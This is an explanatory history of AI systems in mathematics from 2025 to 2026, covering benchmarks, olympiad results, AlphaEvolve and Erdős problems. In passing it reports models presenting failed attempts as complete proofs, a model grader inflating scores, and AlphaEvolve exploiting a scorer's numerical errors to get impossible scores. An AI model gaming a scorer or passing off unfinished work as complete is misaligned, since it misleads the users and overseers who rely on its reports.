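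The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set contained those 45, the December model would have scored at least 15% on it even if it had failed every new problem. The rest of the gap must then come from the model, the computation it used or luck. So the 25% may have been accurate, but the public had no access to the system that achieved it. Public models took most of 2025 to catch up. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the best of them, GPT-5, scored 24.8% in Epoch's measurements that September.

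Some of the problems were only about as hard as the IMO, as bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, so a score of 25% did not mean that a model was a quarter of the way through research mathematics. But Epoch's 2026 audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose across the board once it had corrected them, so the early figures probably understate what the models could do.

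### Who had seen the problems

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticized Epoch for not telling the public, or many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email, and many believed that no AI company would see their work. The first four versions of the benchmark's paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, which appeared the day OpenAI announced o3, acknowledged the company's support.

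Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its deal with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing, for which OpenAI would get only the problem statements. Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that the lack of disclosure had been a mistake and that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder". Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

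Several commenters found a verbal agreement unconvincing. Others worried more that a company could run a benchmark on every experimental version of its model and keep the changes that raised the score, without ever training on the problems. On this view, some contributors who had hoped to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities had instead given one developer a benchmark to optimize for.

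Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A model that had memorized the solutions would presumably have scored far more than 25%, so outright training on them seems unlikely. The subtler use is harder to rule out because it would leave no obvious trace in the score.

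### "Proof or Bluff?"

FrontierMath and the AIME check only the final answer, as did the reward used to train R1. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT tested whether models could prove their answers. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), they used the six problems from that year's US olympiad, the USAMO. They began testing within hours of the problems' publication, so the models then available couldn't have trained on them.

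Each model attempted every problem four times, with instructions to include all the steps. The four judges had been on national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year, and then two of them independently marked each solution on the IMO's 7-point scale. The team added five models after the first round of marking, and the judges could partly tell which were the new models' solutions.

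The team also gave some of the models the marking scheme and a correct proof, and asked them to mark the solutions. The last column of the table shows the marks o3-mini gave.

| Model | Judges' average, out of 42 | o3-mini's marks, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
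| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Those seven produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks. Spending more didn't necessarily help. The o1-pro runs cost $228, compared with 91 cents for those of the best model.

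The answer to Problem 5 is much easier to guess than to prove. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the sum of the *k*th powers of the numbers in row *n* of Pascal's triangle is divisible by *n* + 1 for every positive *n*. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its sum is 2 + 2^*k*, which is 4, 6, 10 and 18 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only 6 and 18 are divisible by 3, which suggests that the answer is all even *k*. That is correct, and on a test like the AIME, guessing it would earn full credit. A proof has to cover every row of the triangle, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

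The models often made that kind of leap, from a pattern in small cases to a general claim. They also called crucial steps trivial and skipped them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. On Problem 5, QwQ worked out that every even *k* has the property, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which seems plausible in this case.

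Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs. The judges noted only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2. The output was therefore of little use to anyone who couldn't check it, and other models couldn't check it either, as the table shows. As a marker, o3-mini inflated its own score about twentyfold and gave its highest mark to QwQ, which the human judges had placed near the bottom. This was a serious obstacle to training, because a loop like R1's could reward whole prose proofs only if something could tell good ones from bad.

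Petrov and colleagues concluded that substantial advances would be necessary, and these advances came within months. In May, Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved one of the harder USAMO problems, and the new R1 earned 30% of the marks, although the problems had been public for two months. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that both companies announced gold-medal-level scores at the IMO in July. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that in the spring, models such as o3-mini already had much of the ability these problems required and needed only small improvements. The speed of the change supports that reading, though this ability was hard to see from a score of 0.9 out of 42.

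Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.5. The best model released before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. Automated marking had also improved, and a panel of three models now gave almost every solution the same score as the human reviewers did.

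## Gold-medal scores in July 2025, and how they were read

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the same result for Google DeepMind. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Both read the official problems in English, wrote their proofs in prose and worked within the students' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without internet access or other tools. Four months earlier, the best available model had earned less than 5% of the marks on the US olympiad.

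### Who marked the proofs

The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. This was the first year the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). OpenAI wasn't part of that arrangement and hired former IMO medallists instead. Three of them marked each proof and had to agree that it was correct, as researcher Alex Wei explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

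In June, Joseph Myers had argued in a Lean community (2025) forum thread that a fair comparison with students requires the IMO's own marking schemes, which are not public. The schemes matter most for incomplete proofs, because they determine partial credit. OpenAI claimed full marks for five proofs and nothing for the sixth problem, and it posted the proofs, so anyone could check them for gaps.

OpenAI's proofs weren't easy to read. Wei called their style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them, but posted the originals for transparency. IMO president Gregor Dolinar described Google's solutions as "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Style also affects marking. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, coordinators can quickly mark a clean proof along expected lines, but have to work out whether a messy, unusual one is valid.

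The coordinators could certify only the proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computation the companies had used and whether people had helped. Luong and Lockhart acknowledged this limit in their announcement.

### What the companies said about their methods

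OpenAI's model reasoned for hours, compared with seconds for o1. It also did a lot of work in parallel. Noam Brown, who worked on the model with Wei and Sheryl Hsu, said the parallel work had a "multi-agent component" but didn't describe the techniques.

A change in training had excited the team early on. The reinforcement learning used for R1 depended on answers that a program could check. Wei had been developing a technique that also improved models at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a proof several pages long. Something still has to decide which proofs earn a reward, and OpenAI didn't say what. Given DeepSeek's warning about neural judges, this is probably the most important detail missing from OpenAI's account.

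Brown said that the team had prioritized general methods over a system built for one contest, and had declined to work in Lean for the same reason. Google's Gemini Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. Google prepared this version more specifically for the IMO, training it on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data, adding general hints about IMO problems to its instructions, and giving it access to a collection of good solutions. Luong and Lockhart didn't say whether the model used that collection in training or during the contest.

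Neither company disclosed its system's size, the cost of the run, the number of parallel attempts or how the system chose which proof to submit. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner and former IMO gold medallist, explained why such details matter by imagining different rules for the students. A team leader might let all six students work on a problem together, or give them several days. The leader might submit only the best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved the problem. Tao thought a student who didn't always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these.

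The exact instructions also matter. Problem 4 asks for every possible starting value of a certain sequence, and all of those values are multiples of 6. The IMO coordinator wrote that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for that problem would basically count as cheating. There is no evidence that either company did this, but the missing details make it hard to compare the two systems with each other or with a student.

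### Public models, with and without a checking loop

Publicly available models did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on new contests before the problems can enter their training data, found that none reached 40% on the 2025 IMO. For each attempt, a model wrote 32 solutions and chose one in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. The best model released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31.6% of the marks. That is about 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze, as Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* noted.

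Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much better results from the same model without further training. Their procedure first prompts the model for a rigorous solution, or for partial results if it can't find a complete one. Most of these first drafts are poor. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it nearly always ran out before finishing the problem. To give it up to 32,768 more, the procedure sends a second request to review and improve the draft.

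The model then receives different instructions and marks the solution step by step, listing every problem without fixing any. A false statement or broken inference is a critical error, and a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument is a justification gap. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revises the solution, and the marking starts again. The procedure accepts a solution only after it has passed five checks, and abandons one that keeps showing serious faults.

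Repeated checks help because a marker that misses an error once may catch it the next time. If each check independently had a 20% chance of missing a particular error, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. In practice, the same model may miss the same error every time. Repeated checks can also reject more sound proofs. A marker that wrongly rejects a sound proof one time in ten would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, which is one reason to let the model clarify its argument and try again.

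With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang didn't fix the number of runs per problem, so their comparison with *MathArena*'s scores doesn't hold computation constant. But *MathArena* then tested the procedure independently on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code became public. Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human participants. This is good evidence that the procedure works and that the public model could do much more than its single attempts suggested.

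### The systems that worked in Lean

Two other companies reported formal proofs of five problems. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its system in *Seed-Prover* (2025). The system first writes lemmas, smaller results that may help with the main proof, and stores the ones that Lean accepts. On its most demanding setting, it proposes about 5,000 conjectures about a single problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work, it has proved several thousand facts and uses a few hundred of the best to attack the original problem. Lemmas that it rarely managed to prove were often crucial.

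Problems 3 and 4 required this setting, so the result isn't comparable to one achieved in four and a half hours. For the geometry problem, ByteDance used a separate program much like AlphaGeometry. The program took two seconds to solve the problem after people had translated it.

The startup Harmonic combined prose and Lean more closely in *Aristotle* (2025). Its system drafts an ordinary proof, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. A search similar to AlphaProof's then tries to prove them. If the main theorem remains unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved and plans new ones. It can also retrain on its own attempts between rounds, as AlphaProof did. The draft proofs usually contain gaps, and some translated lemmas are wrong, but enough are useful to guide the search.

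Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* emphasized that nobody had to mark these proofs. That advantage mattered more when people began using Aristotle on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Why nobody's system solved problem 6

Problem 6 concerns a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

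The obvious arrangement, which leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered, isn't the best one. It needs 2,024 tiles on each side of the diagonal, one for each row of the staircase, or 4,048 in total. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, it needs six tiles, while the following pattern needs only five. Each letter marks one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

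The same idea works on a larger scale because 2,025 is 45 squared. For a grid whose side is *k*², the minimum is *k*² + 2*k* − 3, which gives 5 when *k* is 2 and 2,112 when *k* is 45. A solver has to find this pattern and then prove that no other arrangement of uncovered squares and tiles uses fewer tiles.

Of 630 contestants, 569 scored zero on the problem and six solved it, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Wei said he didn't expect he could have solved it even with months to think and a big hint about the main idea. He thought models were better at problems with many small steps than at combinatorics, which often requires a leap of insight. AlphaProof's failures a year earlier fit that view, since both were on combinatorics problems.

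OpenAI used a lot of computation on problem 6, and the model eventually replied that it had no answer. This was an improvement on the models in the spring's USAMO test, which had hardly ever reported that they couldn't solve a problem. Brown gave another example, of a Stanford professor who had been sending OpenAI the same hard problem after each new reasoning model and had always received a wrong solution. The new model couldn't solve it either, but it recognized that it couldn't.

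### "We didn't learn much from the IMO"

In an August 7, 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that the gold scores showed little about what new things the models could do. The essay relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rates an easy IMO problem at around 5 or 10 and a "brutal" one at 50.

| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's view of what it required |
|---|---|---|---|
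| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Trying the obvious things |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Trying the obvious things |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long argument |

An IMO normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one, which was exceptionally hard. Google had announced in May that Deep Think could solve a USAMO problem rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The five problems the new models solved were all easier than both of those. A system that could barely solve problems rated 30 would therefore have got the same score as one that could solve problems rated 45.

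The solutions didn't suggest much new ability either. Problem 1 is about covering a triangular array of points with *n* lines. When *n* is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with one line fewer, and repeating this reduces every case to three lines. A person can see this in a picture and write it in a sentence. Both companies' models reached it through paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition.

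Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of gaps. A model with a 70% chance of writing a correct proof for each problem would get all five right only 17% of the time. At 95% per problem, that rises to 77%. Prose proofs are also a good test of whether a model can meet a standard that experts recognize but no program can fully check.

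The essay's argument has held up well. Huang and Yang's result fits it, because a public model that needed only repeated checking must already have had most of the mathematical ability. The contest couldn't show how close the best models were to solving hard problems, and within a year models were getting perfect scores at the IMO and settling long-standing conjectures. Epoch AI's "we didn't learn much" was not a claim that little was happening, since it wrote that failing on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

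### Two readings of the same summer

OpenAI released GPT-5 on the day the essay appeared. Many commentators had expected a much bigger improvement on the company's previous models, and took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Three weeks earlier, others had taken the gold scores as a sign that progress was speeding up. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8% in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

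The two groups were looking at different systems, since GPT-5 was not the model that had reached gold. When OpenAI announced the gold score, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. On the same IMO problems, under *MathArena*'s conditions, GPT-5 earned 38.1% of the 42 points, about 3 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The unreleased systems scored 22 points more than Gemini. Someone who judged progress by the products on sale had reason to be disappointed, but those products were a poor guide to what the companies could already do. Even GPT-5 solved five of the six problems when run in Huang and Yang's loop.

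Commentators also disagreed about AI's prospects in mathematical research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus, called that prediction "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), found the gold scores immensely impressive but thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Alpöge released an AI proof of the hypothesis sixteen months later.

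These views were reasonable at the time. Wei, who had every reason to be optimistic, told Sequoia Capital that the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, were "still very far away". He reasoned that a student spends about an hour and a half on an IMO problem, while a research result might take 1,500 hours, and whole fields had worked on the Millennium problems for lifetimes. That comparison is right about people, but the time a person needs to solve a problem is a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to solve it. Litt had partly allowed for this, listing long-term planning and unclear rewards among the obstacles but adding that some or all of them might soon disappear.

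### Perfect scores in July 2026

The next IMO took place in Shanghai on July 15 and 16, 2026. The gold cutoff was 29 points, and seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their models. Xiaohongshu said the companies received the problems after the students had finished, had their models work on them to a time limit without human help, and sent the solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking.

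Anthropic ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 and reported the details in its *System Card* (2026). The model had no tools and wrote four separate solutions to each of the six problems. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. One of the 24 needed a second run because the first had hit the length limit. Six problems are too few to establish that the model never fails. Even if the 24 solutions had been fully independent, 24 correct solutions out of 24 would be compatible with a true failure rate of 12% at the usual 95% confidence level.

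The hard problems were a better test than those of the year before. The median student scored zero on both problem 3 and problem 6, but at least seven students solved each, so neither was quite as hard as the tiling problem had been.

Gold-medal scores had also become cheap to achieve. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding-tool maker Cline, compared eight models on the 2026 problems, with other AI models grading the solutions.

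| Model | Best score, out of 42 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | $0.23 |

The title's claim of a 12-cent gold is generous. Cline ran each model several times, kept its best score on each problem, and left the other attempts out of the price. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one point above the cutoff, so it might well have missed gold under the students' rules. Still, anyone can download this open-weight model, and it did far better than any public model did in *MathArena*'s test a year earlier.

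The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more AI systems he had tried, and concluded that AI had moved "well past IMO math". That seems right for the strongest models, since a test can't rank models that all score 42. The IMO can still separate the smaller and cheaper models, which ranged from the student median of 16 to just above the gold cutoff, and its problems are new every July. Anthropic had already turned to harder material for its own comparisons. In its system card, it also reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly answered about 91% of questions taken from research papers that came out in June 2026.

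## First attempts on open problems, May 2025 to April 2026

Every olympiad problem has a known solution, so even a perfect score shows only that a model can solve problems people have already solved. Some AI systems were already working on unsolved problems. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, an open question in combinatorics. In May 2025, two months before the gold-medal scores, the company announced a more powerful successor called AlphaEvolve. It searched for mathematical objects that a program could measure, such as tight arrangements of spheres, rather than writing proofs. The program could check whether a new object beat the record even if the best possible one was unknown.

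### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and code that runs any program and returns a numerical score. Google's Gemini models read some of the programs tried so far, along with their scores, and propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, adds it to a database, and draws mostly on the higher-scoring programs for the next round.

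The programs usually search for the object instead of writing it down directly. Each one starts from the current record, runs for a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. This compensates for slow language models, because a single edit can start a search that takes little compute and covers millions of candidates.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the kissing number, the maximum number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The number is six in two dimensions, as anyone can check with seven equal coins, but it is unknown in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 balls, up from the previous record of 592.

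*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scorer worked. A program outputs 593 directions, and the scorer places a ball of radius 1 in each direction, touching the central ball. Two balls overlap if the distance *d* between their centres is less than 2, and each overlapping pair adds a penalty of 2 − *d*. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero.

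With six evenly spaced coins, neighbouring centres are exactly 2 apart and the total penalty is zero. With seven, they are only about 1.74 apart, giving a total penalty of about 1.85. Seven coins can never reach zero, but each small shift changes the penalty slightly, and a search can use those changes to reduce it. A scorer that returned only "valid" or "invalid" could not distinguish better invalid arrangements from worse ones. In 11 dimensions, a total below about 10^−20 was small enough for a simple argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

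This result is only a lower bound. Mathematicians had proved that the number is at most 868. Lowering that limit would take a proof about every possible arrangement, which AlphaEvolve could not produce.

### Which problems suit it

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years required.

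The follow-up by Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, covers 67 problems and reports the failures too. AlphaEvolve did best where a smooth score could guide the search. They think it excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They wrote that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights".

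It was also good at exploiting mistakes in the scorer. On one problem about integrals, it always ended up proposing a function so irregular that the numerical integration was inaccurate and produced an impossibly high score.

Expert advice made a large difference. In one problem, the aim is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The record on a standard measure of such sets, where lower is better, was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known type of construction. Georgiev and colleagues write that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)*, a study of how people use the system, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if people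 can quickly write a first program to score solutions but need much longer to write a good one.

### What "open" meant in October 2025

Most of the next attempts were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions across more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By August 2025 he had listed nearly 1,000 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

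The site marks each problem as open or solved, but "open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. In a disclaimer on the problem pages, he warns that he may have missed relevant literature and asks people to search for it themselves.

That autumn the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney pasted one of the problems into ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper that already contained a solution. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then worked together to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

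eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The first post credited GPT-5 with dealing with problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote of ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", as Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, recounts. Weil's post soon disappeared.

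Yet the searches were useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper on the project, explains why people had missed the solution to problem 339. Erdős posed the problem among many others in a 100-page paper, which about 700 later papers cite. Searching for "problem 339" doesn't help, because Bloom's numbering dates only from 2024. A mathematician would normally follow long chains of references or try to guess the right search phrase, but GPT-5 could start from the problem statement. Bloom also thought the model's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

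After the episode, a correct proof was no longer enough for the next announcement. People also expected a thorough search for an earlier proof.

### The first accepted solutions

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university before finishing, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first by an AI working alone. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977.

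Their next attempt, on problem 728, succeeded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a timeline. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in prose, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a formal proof in Lean, which Barreto announced on January 4. But the website's statement of the problem was vague, and other users decided that he had solved only part of what Erdős meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the fuller version and received a positive answer. Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6. Another user, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this problem.

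The problem is about factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. It asks how much larger *a* + *b* can be than *n* if

*a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

Very large values of *a* and *b* give easy examples, so the intended version keeps both below *n* by a fixed proportion. The AI proof shows that the gap *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

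The proof covers only cases where *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then requires one binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m* + *k*, to divide another, the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*.

If *k* = 2 and *m* = 4, the two numbers are 15 and 70, and 15 doesn't divide 70 because 70 isn't a multiple of 3. If *k* = 2 and *m* = 5, they are 21 and 252, and 252 = 12 × 21, so the condition holds.

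A 19th-century theorem by Ernst Kummer explains the difference. The number of times a prime *p* divides the second number equals the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. In base 3, the number 4 is 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries, so 3 doesn't divide 70. The number 5 is 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 involves two carries, so 3 divides 252 twice. The proof therefore needs an *m* that produces enough carries in every prime base.

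Primes larger than 2*k* cause no difficulty. If such a prime *p* divides one of the *k* numbers after *m*, then the last digit of *m* in base *p* is large enough that doubling it forces a carry. The same argument works for higher powers of *p*.

That leaves the primes up to 2*k*. When *m* is written in any of these prime bases, on average at least a third of its digits are large enough to force a carry, which is far more than the proof needs. A particular *m* can still fail if it has unusually few large digits, or if an unusually high power of the prime divides one of the next *k* numbers. The proof counts the failures between some large number *M* and 2*M*, adds them up over all these primes, and shows that there are fewer failures than candidates. At least one *m* therefore works for every prime, although the proof doesn't identify one.

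### What Tao made of it

Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on its first attempt. He added that Erdős's original wording was faulty and that the website's users had only recently reconstructed the intended question, which helps explain why nobody had published an answer. The method wasn't new. Carl Pomerance, who had studied similar questions, told the forum he could probably get a comparable result by adapting one of his earlier papers, and he soon did.

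AI solved problem 729 on January 10 and problem 401 the next day. Sothanaphan shows that both follow from a more general version of the argument for 728, so the three solutions mostly share one idea.

Problem 281, also in number theory, was stronger evidence. Neel Somani obtained the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found the model's proof "rather different" from them.

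Aristotle sometimes fixed errors in the proofs it translated into Lean. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in a proof by ChatGPT. Part of the argument needed a rule that never sends two different inputs to the same output, but ChatGPT's rule sometimes did. The researchers noticed the gap only after Aristotle had finished the formal proof, and they were puzzled that Lean had accepted it. When they translated the Lean code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked.

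### Counting the failures

Tao and others keep a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. Citing that list in early 2026, Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature search. For comparison, Quanta Magazine counts 111 changes from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025. Scientific American also reported, in a passage reprinted by Human Progress, that in many cases models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in dialogue with a mathematician, and that in at least two cases a model had found an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

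So most of the 100 were not new mathematics. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database that tracks attempts, including failures. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems, according to The Decoder.

Google DeepMind got a similar result when it ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine others, which brings the total to 1.9%. *LeanMarathon* (2026) adds that of 200 candidate solutions the team had graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", presumably the same four and nine.

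In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team solved nine of 353 problems, or 2.5%, and reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, each solution cost about $12,000 at $300 an attempt. The rise from 0.6% to 2.5% suggests progress, but the two lists weren't equally hard, because the second team used only problems that already had formal statements. The problems left on the site also get harder on average as models solve the easier ones, so a better model could have a lower success rate.

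AlphaEvolve's 20% isn't comparable with any of these figures because its users chose problems with a score to improve, and even a tiny improvement counted. On another Erdős problem, for example, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

### First Proof

Erdős problems are an unrepresentative sample of mathematics, because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well. Someone may also have already solved any given problem. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published a test meant to avoid both difficulties. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from fields as different as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. Each question had come up in the research of one of the mathematicians, who had proved the answer, usually in five pages or less, but had never put it online or mentioned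 it in a talk.

First Proof published its questions with encrypted answers and released the key about a week later, on February 13. Anyone could try any AI system, with full access to the internet. There was no official marking. The paper asked participants to share complete transcripts and described the exercise as a trial run for a proper benchmark.

Question 4 illustrates the level of difficulty. It takes two polynomials of the same degree with only real roots and combines them into a third by a fixed formula. It also defines a quantity *S* that is small when a polynomial's roots are close together. The question is whether *S* for the combined polynomial is always at least the sum of *S* for the original two. A full answer has to cover every degree. For degree 2, *S* is half the square of the distance between the roots, and a short calculation shows that the two sides are equal. For example,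 if one polynomial has roots 3 apart and the other has roots 4 apart, the combined polynomial has roots 5 apart, because 9 + 16 = 25.

Abouzaid and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one try at many of the questions, and both struggled. OpenAI then ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of the model's proofs, for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were very likely correct. The model solved questions 9 and 10 first, then 6, and two days later 4.

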